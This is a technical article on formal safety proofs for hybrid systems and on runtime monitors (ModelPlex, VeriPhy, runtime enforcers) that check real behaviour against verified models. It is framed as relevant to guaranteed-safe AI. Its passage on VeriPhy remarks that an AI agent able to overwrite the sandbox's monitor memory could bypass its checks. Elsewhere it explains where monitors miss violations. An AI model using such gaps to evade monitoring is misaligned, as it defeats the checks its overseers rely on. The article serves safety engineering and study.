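# What formal safety guarantees survive when the world model behind them is wrong

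## What a safety proof about a model says about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what counts as correct or safe behaviour. Engineers apply it to computer chips, train control and aircraft collision avoidance, where tests can cover only some of the cases. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system. If the system acts on physical surroundings, the description must include a world model, which is an account, usually in equations, of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Every world model omits something, and control engineers have long asked what a proof still guarantees when the omissions matter. The question now applies to AI too, because the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would rest the safety case for advanced systems on proofs of this kind.

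On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model, so if the model contains no Moon, the specification won't either. A proof shows only that the two formal descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". He held that no theory of the relation between model and world existed in 1985.

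Part of such a theory has since come from work on hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. In a computer-controlled car, for example, the software decides at intervals whether to brake, and the car keeps moving in between. The computer scientist André Platzer designed differential dynamic logic to prove properties of these systems, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements it. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (Platzer 2024) lists obstacle avoidance for ground robots, the US aviation regulator's collision avoidance system ACAS X and a federal train control model among the logic's applications. *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser 2014) records his view, consistent with Smith's main point, that verification ultimately reduces the correctness of such systems to the question of whether the model is right.

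### A tank that cannot overflow

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the method with a water tank. A controller sets the flow into and out of the tank, which holds at most m litres and must never overflow. Write x for the amount of water in it and f for the net flow, positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. One round of the model, α for short, begins with the controller's choice:

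f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

The first instruction gives f any real number whatever. The question mark introduces a test, which keeps the runs where f lies between the two limits and discards all others. The lower limit reflects a drain that can carry one litre per second. A stopwatch t then starts from zero, and the round continues with the plant, the part of a hybrid-system model that describes the physical environment:

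x′ = f and t′ = 1, as long as x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε

The water level changes at rate f and the stopwatch at rate 1 while the level is not negative and the stopwatch has not passed ε. This makes ε the longest possible time between the controller's decisions. The asterisk in α* means that these rounds may repeat any number of times.

The safety claim has the form

φ → [α∗]ψ

where φ stands for "0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0" and ψ for "0 ≤ x ≤ m". Read aloud: if the tank starts somewhere between empty and full, and the decision interval has some positive length, then after every possible run of the model the tank is still somewhere between empty and full. The square brackets express "after every possible run". Angle brackets, as in ⟨α⟩ψ, express the weaker claim that at least one run ends in a state where ψ holds.

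The model's infinitely many runs cannot be checked one by one, so the proof relies on an invariant, a condition that follows from the starting condition φ, that every round of α preserves, and that implies ψ. For the tank, the invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and only preservation remains to be checked. After t seconds the tank holds x + f·t litres. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise, and the plant rules out a level below zero. If f is positive, it is at most (m − x)/ε and lasts at most ε seconds, so the controller adds at most m − x litres, which is the room left in the tank. Each round therefore keeps the level safe, and by induction so does any number of rounds.

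If a 10-litre tank contains 8 litres and its controller decides at least every 4 seconds, the largest permitted inflow is (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 litres per second. At that rate, the tank is exactly full when the controller must decide again.

The argument never asks how the controller picks its flow. It covers a cautious controller, an erratic one and a neural network alike, provided each keeps to the limits. Engineers call such a description of all the actions proved safe in each state, with the choice among them left open, a control envelope. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, define it as a nondeterministic program whose every execution is safe, and work through a train at position p and speed v that must stop before a point e. The train can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it decides at least every T seconds. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if

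e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers during one interval of full acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. Kabra and colleagues also require that at least one action be allowed in every state that satisfies the invariant, because otherwise an envelope that forbade every action would count as safe.

Finding these proofs has long taken expert labour, but language models can now find some of them. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose proof steps and KeYmaera X check them, then fed a summary of each failure into the next attempt. They tried five problems that KeYmaera X's existing automation could not solve, including a nuclear coolant system that had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 found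 proofs for all five within a budget of eight runs and 24 dollars. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, the language model's mistakes cannot make a false theorem pass, but it does not check whether the equations describe the plant that someone intends to operate.

### When the proof carries over

A real tank does not obey the equation x′ = f. Pipes disturb the flow, the water level itself affects it, and valves fail. Mitsch and Platzer give the condition under which the theorem nevertheless holds for the real system, which they call γ:

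ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α∗)

Here ρ is the set of all pairs of states such that the system can get from the first to the second. The condition is that every state the real system can reach must also be reachable in the model. The theorem covers every state the model can reach from a safe start, so under this condition it also covers every state the real system can reach from that start.

For the proof to apply, the model must include everything the real system does, but it may also include any amount of behaviour that never occurs. A controller that uses half the permitted inflow is inside the model, and so is one that decides more often than every ε seconds. A controller that decides less often is outside it and can overfill the tank. In the example above, letting in half a litre per second for 5 seconds instead of 4 would put 10.5 litres in a 10-litre tank. The model also permits flows that the tank's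 pipes could not deliver. With 2 litres in the tank and a decision every second, it allows up to 8 litres per second, although Mitsch and Platzer assume an inlet that supplies at most one. This inaccuracy is harmless because the proof covers the possible flows as well as the impossible ones.

To apply to the real system, a safety proof needs a model that is an overapproximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. No model is exact, but the proof does not require an exact one.

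Work on mobile robots shows that a cruder model can be more useful for safety than a more detailed one. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves obstacle avoidance in a model where obstacles can move in any way up to a known top speed. This is a crude description of pedestrians or forklift trucks, because the obstacles have no destinations or habits, but it is true as long as nothing exceeds the top speed. Platzer told Muehlhauser about a different controller, built without verification, whose implementation silently assumed that walls stay still while other agents move. That seems a better description of a building, but the robot still had collisions. The assumption fails at blind corners, where someone may come into view, so a controller has to treat the corner itself as something that may start moving.

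Looser assumptions about the environment also make the robot more cautious. Platzer's postdocs complained at first that the verified robot avoided narrow doorways, but it had to, since an obstacle might rush out from behind the frame. His industrial partners did not find it too cautious for the conditions they had in mind. Some assumption about the environment always remains, and the practical aim is to make it weak enough to be true. Without any bound on the obstacles' speed, for example, the proof fails, because no robot can avoid something that arrives arbitrarily fast.

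Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how often ordinary software stays within a verified model. The software was Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a vehicle which respects the constraints of an abstract model stays within a set tolerance of the arc to its next waypoint, and has the right speed if it reaches the waypoint. He then ran Autoware on simulated routes through Shinjuku in Tokyo, split the recordings into windows that each covered one approach to a waypoint, and tested every window against the constraints. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 83.9% of windows in a lightweight simulator met all the constraints and reached the waypoint, as did 77.3% in a simulator with a physics engine. No window met the constraints but missed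 the waypoint.

The theorem does not apply to the other windows, about one in six and more than one in five. Roughly half of them failed at the model's starting condition. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 5 centimetres, the shares of windows where the theorem applies fell to 63.9% and 43.7%; at 80 centimetres they rose only to 84.9% and 80.7%. A looser tolerance covers somewhat more of the software's behaviour, but the theorem then guarantees less. These shares are probably somewhat high, since they omit the tasks (7 in one simulator and 19 in the other, out of 163) where planning or control failed and left no log. They also come from comparing a model with two simulators, which are models themselves. Smith objected to simulation in general because it does not test the relation between the model and the world.

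No one can prove in advance that the model includes everything the real system can do, because that would take a complete description of the real system. Mitsch and Platzer instead use the model to derive a runtime monitor that checks the inclusion at each step while the system operates.

### Where the setup can be wrong

Platzer's lecture slides on the same method, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, go through the safety formula symbol by symbol and list what could be wrong with each. His list and the sources of deviation named by Mitsch and Platzer reduce to four places where an error can occur.

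The environment may not behave as the plant equations describe. If rain adds 0.1 litres per second to the tank in the example above, a controller that chooses the maximum permitted inflow ends its 4 seconds with 10.4 litres in the tank. Faults and unrealistic assumptions about other agents are mismatches of the same kind.

The agent may differ from its model. Control software is usually far more complicated than the few lines that represent it in a proof, and it may choose a flow outside the envelope or miss its deadline. This mismatch is less likely with an envelope than with a detailed model of the software, because an envelope constrains only what the software does, not how it works.

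Sensing is a separate problem, because the test in the tank model uses the true level x, while a real controller has only a reading. If the sensor shows 7 litres when the tank holds 8, the largest inflow appears to be 0.75 litres per second, and after 4 seconds the tank holds 11 litres. This happens even though the equations for the water were right and the controller kept to its limits according to the reading. The remedy is to put the uncertainty into the model, as Mitsch and colleagues do for the robot's position and speed. A tank controller designed for a sensor error of up to a litre can plan for the worst case of 8 litres and return to half a litre per second. The proof then assumes a limit on the sensor error, which is a much weaker assumption than a perfect reading.

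The specification can also fail to capture what we want. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C into A and B, where the specification is only that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The robot proofs contain a less artificial example. Mitsch and colleagues first prove "passive safety", which requires only that the robot has stopped by the time of any collision, since a moving obstacle can always run into a stationary robot. But a robot can satisfy this and still stop where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. They therefore define a stricter property, "passive friendly safety", which also requires the robot to leave others room to brake. The starting condition φ can be wrong too. Platzer points out that it can be so strict that nobody is ever allowed to switch the system on.

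A specification can be wrong even when the system matches its model perfectly, and then no comparison between the two will reveal the error. Other errors, such as wrong physics, a misbehaving controller or a bad sensor, can make the real system behave in ways the model doesn't allow, which careful observation has at least some chance of revealing.

### Hollow proofs

A faulty controller can also be proved safe under assumptions that each look reasonable. This happens because a failed test in a hybrid program removes the run, and a safety theorem covers only the runs that remain. In the tank model, the test correctly removes flows that the controller must not choose. But a test on the environment can remove the situations that the controller was built to handle.

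*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a safety controller for a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. In each round, the environment places an obstacle at position c and the driving software requests an acceleration of at most A. The safety controller either approves the request or brakes with deceleration B, and the car, at position x with speed v, then moves for up to T seconds. The model assumes that no obstacle appears within braking distance, so c − x ≥ v²/2B. This seems fair, because no controller could stop in time for a closer obstacle. The safety controller approves a request whenever c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2, which ensures that the car will not pass the obstacle during the current interval. It never checks whether the car can still stop afterwards. KeYmaera X nonetheless accepts a proof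 that the car never passes the obstacle, with x ≤ c as the invariant.

In an example with their numbers, the car is standing still with an obstacle 1 metre ahead, T is 1 second, A is 2 metres per second squared and B is 3. The car would cover at most 1 metre in this interval, so the safety controller approves a requested acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. One second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1, so on a real road it would crash. In the model, a new round begins and the environment places the obstacle again, but the assumption now rules out every position less than 0.54 metres ahead, including the obstacle's actual position. In every remaining run, the obstacle has jumped forward out of the car's way. The theorem holds because the model excludes the runs in which the obstacle stays still.

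A variant of the example also assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance within one interval. The car then stays behind the obstacle whatever the safety controller does. The proof still holds if the controller is deleted from the model, so it contains no information about the controller. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no runs and "every run is safe" is vacuously true. Proving that at least one safe run exists would expose this contradiction, but not the problem in the variant, which has many safe runs.

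Selvaraj and colleagues prove that two conditions exclude these errors. The first, which concerns the obstacle that jumps, requires the engineer to state which moves the environment must always be free to make (in the example, the obstacle stays put or moves further away) and to show that each is possible from every state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant x ≤ c fails this condition because it admits the car that is 0.1 metres from the obstacle at 1.8 metres per second, and from there the obstacle cannot stay put. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2B(c − x), meets the condition, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the false assurance disappears. The second condition is that the controller must be needed, meaning that in at least one run the environment, the driving software and the car's motion would break the invariant if the safety controller were absent.

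The corrected controller approves a request only if

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

which is, apart from the names of the variables and the strictness of the inequality, the condition under which the train may accelerate. In the example the right-hand side comes to about 1.67 metres. The obstacle is 1 metre away, so the controller brakes. This version satisfies both conditions.

They cover only these two kinds of modelling error, and someone who knows about roads and obstacles still has to decide which moves the environment must be free to make. A theorem prover cannot make that judgement. Platzer told Muehlhauser that his colleagues also prove mundane properties of a model, which don't matter for safety, to see whether it behaves as they expect. Checks during operation may catch the remaining errors too late. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that, for the car with the faulty controller,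 such a check could detect a violation only when the obstacle failed to jump, and by then the car would already be moving too fast to stop.

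## How a runtime monitor tests the world against the verified model

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method reads a running system's sensors at every control cycle and checks whether the verified model allows what has happened since the last cycle. As long as it does, the safety theorem covers the system. Otherwise, ModelPlex replaces the controller's choice with a fallback action that is safe in the model. Deciding what to compare is difficult because the most obvious checks detect a mismatch only when it is too late to act.

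### Why the obvious checks react too late

A monitor that checks a water tank's safety condition, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, detects an overflow only after the water is over the rim.

Monitoring the invariant can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring the safety condition, because the invariant is often stricter, but the warning still comes too late for the proof to guarantee a safe response. For the car that must stop before an obstacle, the invariant v² ≤ 2B(c − x) requires that the car still has room to brake. The car violates it before the collision, but by then it can no longer stop in time. The safety proof covers the controller only in states that satisfy the invariant, so once a state violates it, no action is proven safe. For the tank, the invariant is the same as the safety condition, so monitoring it gives no earlier warning.

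Checking the invariant can also miss errors in the model, because an invariant describes single states, while a world model mostly describes how one state leads to the next. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 5 litres and the controller has shut the inflow, but a stuck valve still lets in 1 litre per second. Every reading satisfies the invariant for the next five seconds, although the model stopped matching the tank as soon as the valve stuck. As Mitsch and Platzer point out, the invariant only captures what stays true when the model runs, so it gives no information about what the real system does.

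ModelPlex therefore checks whether the model could have produced the change from the previous sampled state to the current one. With one sample per second, it detects the stuck valve when the level reads 6 litres, because the model does not allow a one-litre rise with the inflow shut. The tank still has room for 4 more litres.

### From a proof to arithmetic

Write x, f and t for the values of the tank's variables at one sample, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for their values at the next. Let Υ⁺ stand for the statement that the variables have reached the later values:

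x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺

The check on a pair of states is then a formula in the same logic as the safety theorem:

⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺

This formula means that at least one run of the model starts from the earlier values and ends in the later ones. The safety theorem has square brackets because it must cover every run, but a single run is enough to explain an observation. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a pair of states satisfies the formula exactly when the pair belongs to ρ(α∗), the set of changes that the model allows. A monitor that evaluates the formula at every sample therefore tests whether the model allows each change in the real system.

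Evaluating ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ directly would be too slow for a controller, because a computer would have to search through repeated rounds, free choices of flow and solutions of differential equations for a run that fits. ModelPlex does this work at the design stage. It enters the formula into the theorem prover KeYmaera X as a conjecture, although the conjecture is false for most combinations of values, and the prover simplifies it until only arithmetic remains. The prover removes conditions that hold for all values. It cannot prove the others, because they depend on future sensor readings, and these conditions become the monitor. Each sample that satisfies them completes the proof for the run in progress.

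For the tank, the prover first removes the loop. One round is a special case of any number of rounds, so it is enough to find a single round that explains the change. The instruction f := ∗ becomes "there is a flow f", and the test adds the requirement −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. The differential equation has a simple solution, in which the level is x + f·T after T seconds. The prover can therefore replace the plant with the claim that, for some duration T, the level ends at x + f·T, the stopwatch ends at T, and in between the level is never negative and the stopwatch never passes ε.

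Υ⁺ now settles both unknowns, since f has to be the observed flow f⁺ and T the observed time t⁺. The condition on all the moments in between remains. Quantifier elimination, an algorithm that removes "for all" and "there is" from statements about real numbers, reduces it to conditions on the two ends of the interval. The result is the tank's model monitor, the runtime check that the last observed change of state is one the verified model allows. It requires all of the following:

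−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε (the controller chose a permitted flow)

x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ (the level changed as that flow predicts)

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε (the controller met its deadline)

x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 (the level was never negative)

Quantifier elimination can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but it runs only once, before the system starts operating. Checking a set of readings against the finished monitor takes time proportional to the monitor's length.

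An engineer could write these lines by hand, but mistakes are easy to make even in this small example. Because the model resets the stopwatch with t := 0, the engineer might wrongly write the condition t⁺ = 0. The engineer might also check the level at only one end of the interval. Deriving the lines with the prover's rules prevents such mistakes.

A controller monitor checks an action after the controller chooses it and before the system carries it out. ModelPlex derives it in the same way but leaves out the plant. For the tank, the monitor checks that the chosen flow is within the limits −1 and (m − x)/ε and that the controller has reset the stopwatch.

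### A dangerous choice and a harmless leak

For a tank with m = 10 litres, ε = 1 second and a current level of 9.5 litres, the largest permitted inflow is (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.8, the controller monitor's check fails and the fallback action, such as draining the tank, takes over before any of that water flows. Without the monitor, the level would have reached 10.3 litres.

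Now suppose the controller chooses 0.5, which passes. The model monitor requires x⁺ = 9.5 + 0.5 × 1, so the tank must hold exactly 10 litres after one second. The sensor reads 9.8 because the tank has a small leak, and the model monitor fails. It fails even though the leak has moved the tank away from overflowing, because it tests whether the proof still applies, and the proof covers only a tank without leaks.

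Every physical system would fail a check for exact equality, since no pump delivers precisely the commanded flow. One remedy is to prove safety for a looser model. Mitsch and Platzer give a version of the tank in which the plant contains an inequality instead of an equation. Its simplest form is x′ ≤ f, which means that the level rises at most as fast as the commanded flow and the tank may drain at any speed. The safety proof still works because it only requires an upper limit on the level.

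The new monitor checks whether an average rate within the allowed range would explain the reading. A rise from 9.5 to 9.8 litres in one second is a rate of 0.3, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the leaking tank's reading passes. If rain brought the level to 10.1, the rate would have to be 0.6 and the reading would fail. Checking the average is enough even if the leak fluctuates, because the tank can reach the same states with a constant rate as with a fluctuating one.

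Bohrer, Tan and colleagues chose a different remedy in *VeriPhy* (2018), a system that turns verified models into programs that can run on a robot. They keep the exact equations in the model but relax the monitor. Their example is a robot at distance d from an obstacle, driving towards it at speed v. The exact monitor would require d⁺ = d − v·t⁺. The relaxed one requires

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

so the robot must be at least as far from the obstacle as it can still travel before its next decision. The safety proof uses only this inequality, so it still holds when the robot's path differs slightly from the predicted one. The corresponding condition for the tank is m − x⁺ ≥ f⁺(ε − t⁺). At the end of the interval the right-hand side is zero, and 9.8 litres passes.

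Sometimes the monitor has to be relaxed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes an attempt to protect a learned driving policy with a shield that works only while the model monitor passes. The driving simulator differed so much from the verified model that the exact monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers replaced the exact monitor with a check that the car's state satisfied the invariant.

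Relaxing the check brings back part of the problem with monitoring the invariant. Suppose a tank contains 5 litres, the controller lets in 0.5 litres per second, and rain adds another 0.1. After one second the level is 5.6 litres instead of 5.5. A monitor for the exact equation fails at once, with 4.4 litres of room left, and so does one for the looser model x′ ≤ f. The relaxed check passes, and it keeps passing until a controller that uses all the remaining room makes the tank overflow. A passing check still proves that the current state is safe, but the operators lose the early warning. An engineer who can list the harmless deviations in advance, such as leaks, therefore does better to include them in the model, so that the monitor can still distinguish them from harmful ones.

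### What a passing monitor proves

Two theorems state what follows when the monitors pass. For the model monitor, let ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ be the observed states in order. Theorem 1 is:

if ν₀ satisfies φ, and every pair (νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁) satisfies χₘ, then νₙ satisfies ψ, where χₘ is ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺

If the system started in a permitted state and every change since then has passed the monitor, its current state is safe. The proof is by induction. Each pair of consecutive states that passes is a change the model allows. In sequence, these changes form one run of the model from ν₀ to νₙ, and the safety theorem φ → [α∗]ψ covers every run. The same argument shows that νₙ satisfies the invariant, which the next control decision relies on.

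The theorem also holds for any condition that implies χₘ, such as the arithmetic condition derived above. If a monitor checking such a condition passes, the model can explain the change. The monitor may also fail on changes the model can explain, because the condition may be stricter than χₘ.

For the controller monitor, let ν be the state just before a control decision and ν̃ the state just after it. Write J for the invariant and H for the condition under which the plant can run, which for the tank is x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε. Theorem 2 is:

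if ν satisfies J and the pair (ν, ν̃) satisfies χ꜀, then ν̃ satisfies J, where χ꜀ is ⟨α_ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H)

Here α_ctrl is the controller's part of the model. The theorem also establishes that the verified controller could have made the same decision and that the plant model can continue from ν̃. The proof uses the fact that the plant may run for any length of time up to ε, including zero. A control decision followed by a plant run of zero duration is therefore a complete round of the model, and every complete round preserves the invariant.

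Theorem 2 alone guarantees little about the second after the decision. The safety theorem guarantees a safe level at the next sample only if the water behaves as the plant describes, which it doesn't if it rains. With 9.5 litres in the tank, an inflow of 0.5 litres per second passes the controller monitor, but rain adding another 0.1 litres per second raises the level to 10.1 litres. The model monitor detects the rain only after the tank has overflowed, because Theorem 1 covers the run only up to the latest sample. To look ahead, ModelPlex derives a prediction monitor, which has to assume a limit on how far the real environment can depart from the plant.

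Both theorems also assume that the monitor receives the true value of every variable it uses. If a sensor sticks at a plausible reading, or misreports the level in a way that happens to match the prediction, the monitor's check still passes, but the conclusion about the real tank may be false. Variables that affect neither the model nor its safety condition, such as the water temperature, can change freely and need not be observed. Quantities that the proof treats as fixed, such as ε, must stay fixed, and engineers can add checks for them.

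Some variables in a model have no sensor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that engineers cannot monitor every verified property directly, and recommends documenting which variables a monitor can observe, what history it must keep and when it can soundly detect a violation. Sometimes the unobservable variables can be removed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* proves that, under stated assumptions, the full controller condition is equivalent to a simpler one without the time or the car's effective acceleration. The proof is specific to that paper's car model.

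### Monitors for cars, trains and robots

Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on the water tank and on four models from earlier verification projects: adaptive cruise control, a controller that obeys variable speed limits, the European Train Control System and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The table gives the size of each model, the length of its safety proof and the size of the controller monitor. Monitor size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the formula.

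| Model | Variables and symbols | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the controller monitor | Time to derive the monitor (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | 38 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 969 | 78 | 3.3 |
| Speed limit | 9 | 410 | 163 | 2.1 |
| Train control | 16 | 193 | 153 (older prover) | not reported |
| Ground robot | 14 | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 |

The largest of these monitors has fewer than 200 operators, which a small processor can evaluate in far less than a control cycle. KeYmaera X derived four of them automatically on a laptop. The train control monitor comes from its predecessor, KeYmaera 3, whose monitors tended to repeat similar conditions. For the speed limit model, KeYmaera 3 produced a controller monitor with 2,452 operators, compared with 163 from KeYmaera X. Mitsch and Platzer also had to shorten the older prover's output with unverified software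 and then prove the result correct again, which took more than 1,000 seconds for cruise control and for the robot.

There is less evidence for model monitors, which test the world against the model. KeYmaera X could not yet handle the necessary differential equations in general, and it produced only one model monitor, for the water tank, with 58 operators. KeYmaera 3 produced one for cruise control with 1,111 operators and one for the speed limit model with 19,850, but both took many manual steps. No model monitor is reported for the train or the robot. So in 2016 ModelPlex could automatically check the software of realistic systems, but it had shown a fully automatic check of the physics only for the water tank.

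A simulation of the tank shows why a system needs both kinds of monitor. The tank held at most 1 unit of water, and its controller ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose too large an inflow. The controller monitor rejected the choice, and the fallback action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 units per second entered the tank. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough that draining the tank again kept the level safe.

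The model monitor alone would have detected the bad command only one cycle later, and the controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer see the same failure to detect disturbances in Simplex, a 1990s design that switches from an experimental controller to a trusted one when the experimental one misbehaves. Simplex checks the controller but assumes that the environment matches its model.

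### From the formula to machine code

The monitors are formulas about real numbers, but processors round those numbers, and a rounding error can make a false comparison evaluate to true. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this as the gap that remains after ModelPlex, whose conditions are mathematically correct but are not yet a program.

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors by storing a lower and an upper bound on every quantity. Suppose the level in the 10-litre tank lies between 9.4 and 9.6 litres, with ε still 1 second. The largest permitted inflow then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 litres per second. An inflow of 0.3 is certainly permitted, 0.8 is certainly not, and the result for 0.5 is unknown. A cautious monitor treats "unknown" as a failure. This reduces performance somewhat, but it prevents rounding from turning a failed check into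 a passed one.

Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to carry a safety proof down to the processor. The engineer supplies a model with a safety proof from KeYmaera X, and a controller, which may be any program. VeriPhy generates a sandbox, a small program that wraps the controller and runs in a loop. The sandbox gets a decision from the controller and replaces it with the fallback action if it fails the controller monitor. It then sends the result to the motors, reads the sensors and applies the relaxed model monitor. KeYmaera X proves that every run of this sandbox is safe, and the proof has the same form as the one for the original model.

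The next step replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers. If a calculation exceeds the 32-bit range, the program substitutes infinity for the bound, so the interval still contains the true value. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that whenever the interval version of a formula comes out true or false, the real-number version agrees. They then wrote the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, and used another prover, HOL4, to prove that the program does what the sandbox prescribes. The compiler produces machine code for ARM and x64 processors.

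The end result is a theorem that the system running that machine code is in a safe state if the sensors and motors work as specified, the program doesn't run out of memory, and the model monitor has raised no alarm.

Using three provers adds software that must be trusted, so Bohrer and colleagues used one to check another's proofs. KeYmaera X exports its proofs, which run to about 200,000 steps, and a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL rechecks them. For the robot example this took 6.5 seconds. They still had to trust, among other things, the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines of code), some definitions that they translated between the two by hand, a parser, and the software that solves arithmetic problems within the proofs. They also assumed that the untrusted controller cannot write into the sandbox's memory. This would be a substantial assumption for an AI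 agent that can run code, because an agent that could overwrite the monitor could bypass its checks.

The researchers tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second, with a control cycle of about a fifth of a second. One of the two controllers was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. In simulation, small disturbances caused no alarms, while large disturbances and obstacles that moved towards the robot did. The project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, also mentions a test in the AirSim simulator.

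These trials show that the monitors are fast enough and do not interrupt normal driving, but they also show how much the proof does not cover. The model lets the robot stop instantly, while the real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop, so the researchers adjusted the sensor reading to account for that distance. The sensor can also be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, but the CakeML program treats its readings as exact, so they added a safety margin of about 3 centimetres. They set both margins by calibrating the hardware, and the theorem assumes that the adjusted reading is correct.

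When the model monitor's check fails, VeriPhy gives no safety guarantee. The program leaves its control loop, reports a violation and returns control to the user's code, which can try to stop the robot. Bohrer and colleagues call this a best effort, since a fallback action that is safe in the model may not be safe in an environment that has just stopped matching the model. *HELIX* (2026) continues work on verified compilation with a different target, compiling control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers share.

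### Editing commands instead of replacing the controller

ModelPlex either passes or fails a controller's decision, and a failure triggers the fallback action. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, propose a lighter intervention, an enforcer that sits between the controller and the machine and changes commands only as much as safety requires. It can suppress, delay or insert commands at any moment, including between two samples.

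The enforcer works from a hybrid automaton, which describes a system as a set of modes. Each mode has its own differential equations and a condition that must hold while the system is in it. A switch between modes is allowed only when its own condition is met. An extra mode represents failure. At every sample, the enforcer computes how the state will evolve and whether the current mode's condition will hold until the next sample. If it won't, the enforcer switches to another mode just before the condition would fail.

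The demonstration uses an adaptive cruise control with a faulty controller. A car travels at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another that moves at a constant 13.9, and must stay more than 10 metres away. The controller issues commands to accelerate at 1, 2, 3 and 9 seconds, which would lead to a violation without the enforcer. The automaton permits acceleration only at distances above 100 metres, so the enforcer delays the first command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap passes that threshold. It lets the next two through. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses the acceleration command at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration command at 10.67. After 15 seconds the car is still about 56 metres behind. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, with one command per second.

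Sarwar and colleagues prove that the edited stream always satisfies the safety property and that the enforcer leaves safe commands unchanged. The proof requires that in every safe state some action leads to another safe state, much as a control envelope must never forbid every action. Their formal condition is too weak to guarantee that the enforcer can prevent a violation, because it accepts the "stutter" action, which changes nothing and is available in every state. Every automaton therefore satisfies the condition, including one in which the car has no way to avoid a crash. To rule out such cases, an engineer has to show separately that some action prevents each violation. The method also works only for classes of hybrid automata for which a computer can decide which states are reachable.

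Compared with ModelPlex, the enforcer intervenes more precisely but relies more heavily on its world model. Between samples, it predicts the gap to the car in front by solving the automaton's equations, which in the demonstration assume that this car never changes speed. The published algorithm sets the automaton's starting state from the sensors, then computes each later state from the previous one without comparing predictions with observations. If the car in front brakes, the enforcer keeps editing commands based on the wrong gap, whereas a model monitor's check would fail at the next sample. A model monitor could be added to check the enforcer's predictions. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and imperfect observations to future work.

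## Deviation bounds, fallback actions and the limits of sensors

Mitsch and Platzer note that the model monitor detected the unmodelled inflow in the tank simulation in time only because the inflow was small. With a large enough inflow, the tank would have overflowed before the next sample.

### Harm between two samples

Sampling more often shortens the gaps between readings but never removes them. In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, Platzer and Clarke (2007) proved that no choice of samples can make up for these gaps. Their algorithm must decide whether a changing quantity ever reaches a harmful value. It can look up the quantity, its rate of change and its higher derivatives at any moments it chooses. If the quantity never reaches a harmful value, the algorithm must report "safe" after finitely many look-ups, but it may run forever if harm does occur.

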